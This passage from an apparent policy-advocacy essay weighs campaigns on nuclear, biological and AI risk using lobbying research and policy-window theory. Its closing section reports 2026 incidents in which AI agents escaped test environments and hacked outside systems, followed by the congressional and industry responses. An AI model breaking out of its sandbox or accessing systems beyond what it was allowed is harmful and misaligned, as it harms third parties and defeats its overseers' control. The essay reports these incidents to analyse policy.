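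ICAN's president, Melissa Parke, told reporters at the review conference that the conference had already affected the nuclear powers. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans, and France had expanded a law on compensation for people its tests had harmed. The timing fits her claim, although both issues are decades old and had their own campaigners. Even if the conference prompted both decisions, they help past victims and do not change the chance of a nuclear war.

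Investment should be a better test, because investors can respond to stigma even when their governments do not. The figures initially favoured ICAN. Muñoz's *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry* reported that the number of institutions with significant financial exposure to nuclear weapon producers had fallen by a quarter since the treaty came into force. But PAX and ICAN's *Investing in the Arms Race*, published in April 2026, counted 301 such institutions, up from 260. They held over $709 billion in the producers' shares and bonds, $195 billion more than in the previous analysis.

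Part of the $195 billion could reflect rising share prices, and the later count covered 25 producers instead of 24. Many institutions have also kept their policies against investing in nuclear weapons. Others announced changes to theirs during the past year, as governments and arms makers pressed investors to put money into defence. Any effect the stigma had on investors was too weak to withstand that pressure. In any case, the nuclear states pay for their arsenals mainly out of taxes, so a producer that loses a pension fund's investment can usually find another shareholder and keep its government contract.

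Some opponents fear that the treaty could do harm by drawing attention and effort away from the older non-proliferation system, which has kept the number of nuclear-armed states small (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). Several countries, including Poland and South Korea, have begun to talk more openly about acquiring nuclear weapons, but their worries about Russia, North Korea and the reliability of American protection explain this better than the treaty does.

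Campaigning in allied countries may be a more promising way to reduce the risk. Norwegian People's Aid lists Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands among seven countries that host another state's nuclear weapons or allow their deployment, which the treaty forbids. If one of them joined, it would have to send the weapons away, so a win in a single host country would bind a government that contributes to the danger. However, the state that owns the warheads could move them to a neighbouring country.

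### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, did bind the most important actors. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all joined at the start. The convention bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, and nearly every country now belongs to it. Norwegian People's Aid counted 14 states still outside at the end of 2025.

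The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. While the convention was coming into force, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise but secretly developed biological weapons. It grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect the site, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, did not acknowledge that the military was responsible until 1992.

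So the treaty served mainly as cover for the Soviet Union, which ran the largest programme. It also changed less in the United States than it might seem to have, because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the negotiations finished. The treaty has probably discouraged other governments, because a state that wants such weapons now has to hide them, which is expensive. But an advocate in 1972 who assumed that the Soviet signature meant the end of the Soviet programme, the most dangerous in the world, would have been wrong.

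Verification is harder for biology than for missiles. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence quickly. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system before the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose honest companies' secrets. Governments have not agreed on a system since. A group campaigning today for a stronger Biological Weapons Convention would be asking for verification, the part that governments have found most difficult for half a century.

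### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A gene synthesis screening law would apply to private suppliers, which are easier to inspect than a secret military programme. Most suppliers say they favour screening. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium voluntarily check both the sequence ordered and the customer, and the consortium has long claimed that they hold about 80 percent of the world market. American officials under both parties have also supported screening.

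Yet voluntary screening leaves large gaps. In 2023 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. A law that only required suppliers to have a screening system might have changed very few of those results. To pass the second test, the law would have to make inspectors place such orders themselves and penalise suppliers that failed to catch them.

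The United States came close to a partial requirement. In 2024 the Biden White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screened their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan again endorsed screening for institutions that receive federal funds. Neither plan would require companies to screen orders from customers without federal funding, a group that would probably include a person planning an attack.

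A law could close that gap. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require the Commerce Department to write mandatory rules. It had not become law by mid-2026.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* treats DNA screening as the standard example of how slowly even cheap and obvious safety measures advance, and attributes such delays in general to policymakers' low awareness of catastrophic risks. Low awareness is probably only part of the explanation here, since officials in two administrations knew enough about screening to write it into their plans. It also seems that nobody with power stood to lose anything from the delay. Few voters have heard of the issue, and a new administration had little reason to rush its predecessor's policy. A measure can have broad support of this kind without being a high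 priority for anyone.

Even a well-enforced American law would leave some ways around it. Suppliers post DNA across borders, and benchtop machines let laboratories make short pieces themselves. A good bill would cover imports and the sale of those machines, but it couldn't stop a buyer in another country from using a supplier there. The European Commission proposed screening duties in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. If both markets required screening, most large suppliers would have a commercial reason to screen everywhere, so the American fight matters more than the country's own share of the danger suggests.

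### Enforcing the EU AI Act

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

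The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to fix a problem. In serious cases it can restrict a model or order it off the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission does not appear to have fined any model developer so far. That means little on its own, since a fine normally comes at the end of a long investigation. For example, the Commission opened a case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, the first fine under that law. The Commission can also ask AI companies for information privately, so outsiders may not see the first uses of its new powers.

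*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes it as entirely plausible that the AI Act will lead to no meaningful penalties, even for companies that are plainly breaking it. Its author, writing before the enforcement powers took effect, expected officials to enforce the Act only if AI risks became a bigger political issue, which his own think tank is trying to bring about. If the Act were enforced, though, companies would have much to improve. The paper reports that SaferAI, which rates companies' management of AI risks, gave its highest score, 35 percent, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice found at any of its competitors would reach 59 percent.

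The AI Act does fairly well on the first and third tests. It covers companies that sell models in the EU wherever they are based, so a developer cannot escape it by staying in California. The developer could withhold a model from the EU, but it would lose a large market. The Commission has much less power over a model that a company uses only internally in the United States, and some accounts of how people might lose control of AI begin with a model used this way.

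For an advocacy group in Brussels, the most valuable fight may now be over how the Commission uses an existing law. Officials make those decisions, and a suitable demand would be a larger technical staff or a formal investigation of a specific failure. Such fights attract less attention than a new bill, but without them, the law that advocates spent years working on may go unused, like a national catastrophe plan that a government adopts and then ignores.

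### How long a win lasts

People who estimate the value of policy campaigns have often assumed that, without a win, the law would have passed about five years later anyway. The economist Zachary Freitas-Groff tested that kind of assumption in *Persistence in Policy*. He collected more than 800 state policies that American voters had decided in close referendums since 1900 and checked whether each was in force in later decades.

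Policies that pass are usually more popular to begin with than policies that fail, so a simple comparison of the two would be misleading. Freitas-Groff therefore compared only referendums that ended within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Whether a measure gets 49.8 or 50.2 percent is close to chance, so a later difference between narrow winners and narrow losers is probably due to the result itself. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

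A century after the vote, just under 80 percent of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had barely failed. Many of the failed policies were adopted within the first few years or decades, but after that the gap mostly stopped narrowing. Freitas-Groff found no sign that voters grew to like the policies they had adopted. His data best fit the explanation that people stopped paying attention, so whether a law was in force had little to do with what voters currently wanted.

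Freitas-Groff suggests that getting a policy passed could keep it in place for an extra hundred years or more on average. Advocates should be careful about using that number because the main data concern state referendums, although smaller samples of legislation and foreign votes looked similar. Bills in Congress were a partial exception because failed bills often passed later in a weaker form. Popular policies also seem to gain less from an early win. In his simulations, the effect after a century was about a quarter smaller for measures with more than 55 percent support.

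A larger problem for existential risk is that he measured whether a policy was still in force, not whether it was still doing any good. The ban on biological weapons was in force throughout the years of Biopreparat. A rule about today's AI models could also remain law long after companies had moved to a technology it does not mention. His results also do not cover executive policies such as the Biden framework on DNA, which a new president can set aside without Congress.

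Very old institutions are poor evidence of how long a typical reform will last. Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* mentions Iceland's parliament, founded in 930, and a Japanese temple-building firm that lasted more than 1,400 years, but it presents them as rare cases. Nobody keeps a list of the medieval parliaments that soon ended, so the survivors can't show how long such institutions usually last. The losing referendums in Freitas-Groff's research provide the comparison that these examples lack.

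A law's lasting longer adds to the risk a campaign removes only if the law would not have passed soon anyway. Suppose a law removes 0.01 percentage points of risk a year for 50 years. If nobody else would ever have passed it, the campaign has removed half a percentage point. If another group would have won the same law three years later, the campaign has removed only three years' worth of risk, or 0.03 points, however long the law survives.

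Campaigns that lose often try again. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) studied 1,640 local American referendums on paying to preserve open land, using the same comparison of narrow wins with narrow defeats. Nearly half of the towns that narrowly lost tried again within five years, and over a quarter passed a measure in that time, but the losing towns never fully caught up in funding. Putting a land purchase back on the ballot is also easier than bringing a contested regulation back to a legislature, so a quarter may be too high an estimate for bills on AI or biosecurity.

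How much a few years matter depends on when the danger comes. Someone who expects the critical decisions about AI within five years should give almost no weight to a law's prospects in 2100, and a three-year head start could be most of the available benefit. Engineered pandemics may remain possible for as long as people can make DNA, so decades of protection against them would matter much more.

Freitas-Groff also found that policies lasted somewhat longer when the public had shown little interest in them. This favours obscure fights, where a generation may pass before another legislator sponsors a defeated bill. A group can check whether a bill is likely to return by looking up how often legislators have introduced similar ones and asking the sponsors whether they would try again after a defeat.

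## Estimating whether advocacy can change the decision

To use the formula for a fight's value, a group has to estimate how much its campaign would raise the chance of winning. It is safer to start with a base rate, meaning how often comparable efforts have succeeded, and then adjust for the details of the group's own bill. Advocates usually start with those details, such as a friendly senator or a good first meeting, but nearly every campaign has some like them.

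For American federal policy, the best base rate comes from Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues' *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They thought earlier research had relied too much on famous cases and on bills that reached a vote. They wanted a random sample of everything lobbyists work on, but no list of that exists. Instead, they sampled organisations from federal lobbying disclosures, with more active organisations more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. The answers ranged from trade with China to how much a public health insurance programme pays clinical social workers for treating patients in nursing facilities.

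This gave them 98 issues. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, grouped the participants on each issue into sides by the outcome they wanted, and followed the issues for about four years.

| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

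About 60 percent of the efforts had therefore changed nothing after four years. But when policy did change, it usually changed a lot. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, cut the sulphur it allowed in petrol by 90 percent. Baumgartner and colleagues attribute this pattern to officials' limited attention. Officials seldom reopen a policy unless they think it is seriously wrong, and by then they have little reason to stop at a small adjustment.

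Lobbying also takes a long time. On 62 of the issues, it began before the first two-year period and continued afterward. Farm groups that wanted to sell food to Cuba had their bill reintroduced in every Congress from 2001, but it never came close to passing.

These figures don't mean that any given bill has a 40 percent chance. Only about 2 percent of bills introduced in a typical recent Congress become law, although some others pass as parts of larger bills. The sample includes only issues that someone was paying a lobbyist to work on, and a change on an issue did not always please the people who had asked for one. On 22 issues, rival groups wanted different changes. The figures also come mostly from Congress and are more than twenty years old. They average ordinary periods together with policy windows, when change is much easier.

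### Why money seems to matter so little

Baumgartner and colleagues recorded every organisation's lobbying expenses, campaign contributions, staff, members and assets, and the number of former officials it employed. They concluded that these resources explained less than five percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52 percent of the issues.

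Campaigns still need money. Resources predict outcomes poorly partly because a well-funded push for change usually provokes a well-funded defence. One side had a large advantage in resources on only 19 of the 98 issues. When the sides are evenly matched, resources can't predict the winner, but a side that stopped spending would probably lose. Defenders with a large advantage preserved existing policy on six of seven issues, while challengers with a large advantage won a change on five of twelve, about the same as the rate for the whole sample.

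Coalitions also mix rich and poor members. Telephone companies that wanted to abolish a federal tax on phone service paid for the whole campaign and recruited consumer groups to give it a public face. When a coalition wins, its poorest members count as successful too, which weakens any link between an organisation's wealth and how often it wins.

Baumgartner and colleagues also argue that existing policy already reflects past power. When they were writing, American banks collected fees on student loans while the government guaranteed repayment, so the banks took no risk. A researcher who looked only at new proposals might see the banks gain nothing from Congress in a given year and conclude that they had no influence, although the law already gave them most of what they wanted. In slides for a class, Baumgartner (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, reduced the argument to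 two lines, in which E stands for chance:

- Policy = Power + E
- Change in policy = Change in power + E

The balance of power hardly changes in two years, so policy changes over that period would be due almost entirely to chance. On this account, money could largely determine policy and still show no relation to short-term changes in it. Such advantages can be lost, as when Congress ended new lending under the banks' scheme in 2010.

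The argument is persuasive but difficult to test with these data, because money and change would also be unrelated if lobbying were useless. It probably also fits old policy issues better than new ones. The United States has few rules on advanced AI partly because the technology is recent, so companies that want to keep it that way have the advantage of defending the status quo without having had to fight to establish it.

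*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, seems to conflict with the weak results for money. It compares policy decisions with the positions of voters and interest groups on 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002, according to The Journalist's Resource. After controlling for the views of richer Americans and organised interests, Gilens and Page found that average citizens' preferences had almost no separate effect. They estimated that the government had a 16 percent chance of adopting a proposal that powerful groups strongly opposed, and a 47 percent chance if those groups strongly favoured it.

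Gilens and Page looked at the positions of a few dozen leading groups and industries on issues that Sunlight Foundation's *American Oligarchy* (2014) describes as highly salient. Baumgartner and colleagues looked at the resources of everyone involved in an issue, and many of their issues were obscure. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* tries to reconcile the two studies' findings by arguing that a small top tier of organisations gets what it wants through a constant presence in Washington, while the efforts of the rest cancel out. In 2009, a non-business group had to spend about $940,000 on lobbying to rank among the top 100 such groups, and a business had to spend nearly $5 million to rank among the top 100 businesses.

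This is plausible, but the foundation's figures show only that lobbying is concentrated. Baumgartner and colleagues found no advantage for sides that included organisations from *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies. Their disagreement with Gilens and Page may be partly because some of those organisations were fighting each other, whereas Gilens and Page subtracted the groups against a proposal from those in favour. Neither method can show that lobbying caused the results, because powerful groups may support proposals that officials already like.

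### Experiments on legislators

Researchers can get around this problem with an experiment in which they choose at random which legislators the advocates contact. If those legislators then support a bill more often than the others, the contact is probably the reason.

Messages from constituents have produced the largest effects. In a study published in 2009, Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University tested an email campaign on New Hampshire legislators. According to the online essay *Writing Your Representatives*, each legislator received three messages on average, and the campaign raised votes for a bill by 20 percentage points. Bergan and Rick Cole then tested phone calls in Michigan. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) reports that legislators who received at least one call were 11 to 12 percent more likely to support a bill, regardless of their party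 or how competitive their district was. Some legislators got 22 calls and others 33 or 65. There was no sign that 65 calls worked better than fewer, but the experiment was too small to compare the numbers reliably.

Each experiment concerned one bill in a state legislature. A New Hampshire representative has only about 3,000 constituents, so he or she may notice three emails. Members of Congress were receiving 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013.

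A campaign can also move votes without changing the result, as when it wins over ten legislators on a bill that still fails by thirty votes. *Writing Your Representatives* models this by using past votes in Congress to estimate how often a shift of a given size would have reversed the outcome. Its median estimate is that changing one outcome takes 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress, or $440,000 and $58 million if volunteers' time is given a dollar value. The estimates for Congress range from $4 million to $500 million, so the model is less useful for setting a budget than for showing how much harder it is to change outcomes in Congress.

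Professional lobbying has done worse. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. In a southern state, a disabled veteran briefed legislators in their offices on veterans' bills that the researchers had picked at random. Legislators co-sponsored 13.5 percent of the bills in his assigned briefings, compared with 16.3 percent in the control group. After adjusting for differences between the bills, the researchers estimated that his briefings lowered support by 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points. The briefings may therefore have had a small positive effect, but a large one is unlikely.

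The other three experiments took place in a northern state, where lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators about education funding and the researchers counted supportive tweets. Hardly any legislators tweeted, and the emails made no measurable difference. These tests were weaker because in two of them the control group also received a request to tweet, so the researchers were testing only whether a one-page research report helped. The experiments also left out party leaders, who have the most control over a budget.

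In the southern state, a member of the legislature's staff gave the same briefings to other legislators, who co-sponsored 26.7 percent of the bills covered. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than lobbyists. But the staffer happened to get more of the popular bills, and the adjusted gain was only four percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the gain could have been due to chance. An earlier experiment with the same staffer did find a gain of about five points, which makes their conclusion more believable.

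Camp and colleagues acknowledge that their lobbyists arrived after most of the drafting was over. Lobbyists may have more influence when they help write a bill or persuade the few people who control its progress. One or two contacts also can't reproduce a relationship built over years. In another experiment they describe, lobbying legislators' staff raised public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner instead of meeting in the capitol.

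Money seems to help people get meetings in Congress. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The organisation told a randomly chosen group of offices that the members were donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew this. These donors were not wealthy or well known, so the advantage may be greater for people who are. Kalla and Broockman did not measure what officials did after the meetings.

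No newer experiment seems to settle the matter. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) estimates modest effects using a statistical model of votes in Congress, with campaign contributions as a proxy for contacts with lobbyists. The experiments give a small group some reason to recruit constituents and cultivate trusted legislative staff, but little reason to expect much from sending every office a policy brief.

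### What makes a decision easier to move

A campaign's strength relative to its opponents makes some difference. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that a side seeking change had a 17 percent chance of success within two years if its resource advantage over its opponents was in the lowest fifth, and 32 percent if it was in the highest fifth. The relationship disappeared after four years. The mere presence of organised opponents had no clear effect, so a group need not give up on a bill because one trade association opposes it.

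Splitting an industry can be more useful than outspending it. In the fight over sulphur in petrol, car makers joined environmentalists because cleaner fuel would reduce exhaust emissions, which left oil refiners with few allies. The scientific evidence was also unusually strong. Advocates are often divided too, and reluctant legislators can use a disagreement between two safety groups as a reason to wait.

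Low salience, meaning little attention from the public and politicians, has mixed effects. Policy changed on 9 of the 29 issues with the lowest salience and on 19 of the 34 with high or very high salience. The difference was not statistically significant, and the causation may partly run the other way, because journalists and politicians take an interest in bills that look likely to pass. Still, these figures don't support the idea that obscure bills pass more easily. Obscurity may increase a single group's effect, because legislators have fewer fixed positions on an obscure subject and fewer people are contacting them about it.

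Agencies can be a good place for obscure fights, but industries know this too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, published a review of *Lobbying and Policy Change* that contrasts it with Marcus Ethridge's view that interest groups have more influence over agencies than over Congress. Ethridge thinks organised groups have the advantage in agencies because the general public is not organised. A safety group could also benefit from this if it can keep following technical rule-making for years.

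The main disadvantage of working on an obscure issue is that people in power may not bother to act on it. More than 40 percent of the sides in Baumgartner and colleagues' sample had trouble getting attention or support. A committee chair can schedule a hearing and party leaders can grant a vote, so one sponsor with that power may help more than a dozen without it.

The evidence is strongest for the president's influence. Advocates of a change had a 24 percent chance of success within two years if the administration did not oppose it, but only a 6 percent chance if it did. In a dispute over cheap generic AIDS drugs for Africa, the pharmaceutical companies had more resources than the health and human rights groups opposing them. Congress dropped the measure the groups supported, but President Clinton put it into effect by executive order.

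The evidence about other powerful allies is less consistent. In one version of the analysis, the side with more allies in the White House and the congressional leadership won on 45 percent of the issues. Baumgartner later reported 78 percent, after excluding ties and issues with no opposing side. Each figure comes from about 30 issues or fewer. Support from committee leaders and senior agency officials did not clearly improve challengers' chances once the researchers controlled for other factors. Such people may also join a campaign because they expect it to win, so their support may be partly a sign of success rather than a cause.

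Blocking a measure is much easier than passing one. Supporters of a bill have to get it through committees and floor votes in both chambers and then past the president, while opponents need to stop it only once. If the administration was not pushing for change, a side defending existing policy had an 88 percent chance of keeping it for two years. But a new group that joins such a defence can raise that chance by at most 12 percentage points, because the bill will probably fail without its help. When the administration wanted a change, the defenders' chance fell to 29 percent. A group has more room to make a difference in those fights, although they are harder to win. Defenders may also have to win more than once. On ten of the issues in the sample, policy stayed the same for the first two years and then changed significantly in the next two.

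### Why success rates mislead

Advocacy groups like to publish the number of campaigns they have won. That number is weak evidence of their influence, because groups choose fights they expect to win. Suppose one group joins ten campaigns that each have an 80 percent chance of success and makes no difference to any of them. It wins about eight. Another group backs ten bills that each have a 5 percent chance of passing and raises each chance to 20 percent. It wins about two, and on average 1.5 of those laws would not have passed without it. A donor who compared the two records would probably fund the first group.

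The same problem affects the base rate. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that lobbyists prefer to spend their time on issues with some chance of success, so hopeless issues never entered the study's sample. They were somewhat surprised that 60 percent of the issues in it still saw no policy change. If experienced lobbyists have all avoided a group's proposal, the group should probably put its initial estimate of success well below the base rate.

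Selection can also hide influence. Patients in intensive care die more often than other patients, even though treatment helps them, because they were sicker to begin with. Similarly, organisations may spend the most on their hardest fights, which would make spending look less effective than it is.

A better test is to compare the bills a group worked on with similar bills it left alone, which requires good records. Butler and Miller (2022) note in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* that few legislatures publish systematic information about lobbying on each bill. Their study used records of organisations' positions from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin. A group working elsewhere can keep a list of the fights it considered and turned down, then check what happened to them. The bills it turned down were probably less promising from the start, so the comparison will somewhat overstate the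 group's influence, but it is still more informative than a list of victories.

### From a base rate to an estimate

Suppose a group is considering a two-year, $1 million campaign for a federal law that would make all suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, like the bill from Senators Cotton and Klobuchar. It should first write down what would count as a win, which here is a mandatory law signed within two years. A hearing or a new voluntary code would not count.

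Next, the group can start its base rate at 24 percent, the chance of success for a side that seeks change without opposition from the administration. That figure includes modest changes, but a mandatory law would be a significant one. Of the 30 changes that Baumgartner and colleagues recorded in the first two years, 17 were significant, so the group could reduce the base rate to about 14 percent.

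The group then adjusts the base rate for the details of the fight. The bill has a sponsor from each party, and most suppliers say they favour screening, but the issue has gone unresolved under two administrations, and nobody with power seems to treat it as urgent. The base rate also includes the effect of some advocacy, because it comes from issues that already had lobbyists working on them. The group might estimate a 10 percent chance of a law without its campaign. This is a judgement, and another group could reasonably choose 5 or 15 percent.

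The campaign's effect is easier to estimate in stages, because it is easier for an advocate to judge whether a committee chair can be persuaded than whether $1 million will produce a law. In this invented example, each percentage assumes that the bill has passed the previous stage.

| Stage | Without the campaign | With the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Committees approve the bill | 50% | 60% |
| Leaders schedule a vote or add it to a larger bill | 40% | 45% |
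| Both chambers pass it and the president signs it | 50% | 50% |
| The bill becomes law | 10% | 13.5% |

The campaign appears to add 3.5 percentage points. But if another organisation has a one in four chance of doing the same work anyway, the counterfactual gain is 3.5 × 0.75, or about 2.6 points. The group should lower this estimate further if the campaign might provoke opponents who are currently paying no attention.

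Finally, the group can compare the result with outside evidence. Challengers with strong resources had chances 15 points higher than those with weak resources, but $1 million would probably close only part of that gap, and resources may not have caused all of it. The experiments by Camp and colleagues suggest that one round of briefings would add little or nothing. An estimate of 2.6 points is therefore defensible only if the campaign is sustained and can reach the people who control the bill's progress. A sensible range might be zero to six points.

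The earlier comparison of three fights assumed that $1 million would add ten points to the chance of a DNA screening law. If it adds 2.6 points instead, the expected reduction in risk falls from 0.005 to about 0.0013 percentage points, and the law moves from second place to last, behind the AI treaty. But the estimates for the treaty and the AI audit law were also guesses and would probably shrink if revised the same way, so the group should revise all three before ruling any out.

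## Choosing the moment

Any estimate of a campaign's chances averages over good and bad times to ask. A bill with a 10 percent chance of passing over two years might have almost no chance in most of those months and a fair chance in the few weeks after a disaster. Such a period is called a policy window. The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea in a 1984 book on the American federal government, and much of the advice advocates get about timing still starts from it.

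### Problems, proposals and politics

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that Kingdon saw problems, proposals and politics as separate streams of activity that can develop in any order. He rejected the textbook sequence in which officials notice a problem, ask experts for options and choose the best one.

Officials take only a few problems seriously at a time. They start paying attention to a problem when a statistic suddenly changes, an existing policy visibly fails or an accident makes the news. They pay little attention to steady unemployment of 10 percent but a lot to a rise from 6 to 10 percent. Proposals develop much more slowly. Researchers, congressional staff and interest groups pass ideas around for years, and the ideas that survive tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to most specialists. Politics here means elections, changes of personnel,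 the strength of organised interests and what politicians believe the public mood is.

Policy changes significantly when officials are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal exists and they have a motive to adopt it. Officials usually turn to other problems before anyone can write a proposal from scratch. Successful advocates therefore "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", as Kingdon puts it. Even so, most opportunities to change policy pass before anybody uses them.

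Kingdon was mainly explaining how issues reach the agenda, and many issues that get there go no further. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, describes a later version of the theory with two windows. In the agenda window, a proposal is matched to a problem and officials take it up. In the decision window, the proposal has to survive vetoes, party bargaining and vote counts. An advocacy group can therefore do very well in the agenda window and still get nothing adopted.

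Critics complain that researchers tend to identify windows of opportunity only after a policy has changed. Cairney and Zahariadis accept that this problem isn't fully resolved. The theory is therefore more useful as a list of things to have ready than as a way of predicting when a bill will pass.

### Disasters and long periods of stability

Thomas Birkland studied the accidents and disasters that Kingdon called focusing events. He defines such an event as sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, the harm falls on a particular place or community, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time (quoted in full in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021, *During Disaster*). Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will attract.

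Disasters and other shocking events vary widely in how much they change policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings get enormous attention in the United States but seldom change policy, partly because rival groups promote competing accounts of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that policy windows tend to open after repeated experience of the same failure rather than after a single event. According to Signé, an event has more effect if its causes are clear and organised groups are ready to act on it. Opponents organise too, and Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that groups often work to expand or contain an issue after an event.

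Frank Baumgartner, whose lobbying research supplied the base rates for federal campaigns, developed a broader theory with Bryan Jones that policies stay much the same for long periods and then change rapidly. They call this punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones, 2000) attributes the stability to "policy monopolies", in which a small set of officials and interest groups controls a subject, and a widely accepted idea of what the subject is about makes their control look reasonable. Pressure from outsiders provokes counter-pressure, much as a thermostat responds to a drop in temperature.

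Occasionally the process reverses, so that each change makes the next more likely. Politicians talk about an issue, the public becomes more worried, and the politicians talk about it more. Challengers can help by taking the issue to a different institution. Mississippi's attorney general sued the tobacco industry using new legal theories, and the eventual settlement cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, warns against equating these rapid changes with single events. An event can start a process that lasts for years, so a group that gets nothing in the first month after an accident may still be near the beginning of that process.

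### Having a text and somebody free to use it

For a small group, the most obvious lesson is to write the bill before anybody wants it. The group also needs a likely sponsor in each party, allies who have already agreed to endorse the text, and answers to the main legal objections. This costs little compared with a full campaign. But proposals about AI go out of date quickly, so somebody has to keep revising them.

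Keeping staff free is harder, because funders usually pay for planned work. A group of five could agree with its funders that two staff members may drop their current projects for a month if a window opens. The time should come from work that can wait, such as a report, rather than from regular contact with the officials the group will need to call.

Some opportunities to change policy come on a schedule, such as annual budgets, defence bills and the start of a new Congress, so groups can prepare for them. In the American system, advocates can also attach a proposal to a larger bill that is already moving through the legislature, if they have the clause ready.

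### The AI incidents of 2026 and the response

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the two models involved was an unreleased prototype and that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

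These incidents fit most of Birkland's definition because they were sudden and rare, and suggested worse harm to come. But the immediate damage was to computer systems few voters had heard of, and the public learned the facts in stages. Anthropic's disclosure probably mattered a good deal, because it made the OpenAI break-in harder to dismiss as one company's mistake.

Congress responded within days. On the day of OpenAI's admission, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a framework for testing the most advanced models before release. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reports that a company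 that disobeyed such an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and independent reviews of developers' safety work.

In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade. On 12 September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that called for slower development of AI's capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. The House had one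 working week left before a break lasting until after the midterm elections.

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company undertook to do four things:

- monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking;
- give an internal team the job of checking that the monitoring works;
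- bring in an outside auditor or evaluator;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of the process.

The commitments cover roughly the right subjects, but nobody can enforce them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord includes no common auditor and no single testing method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

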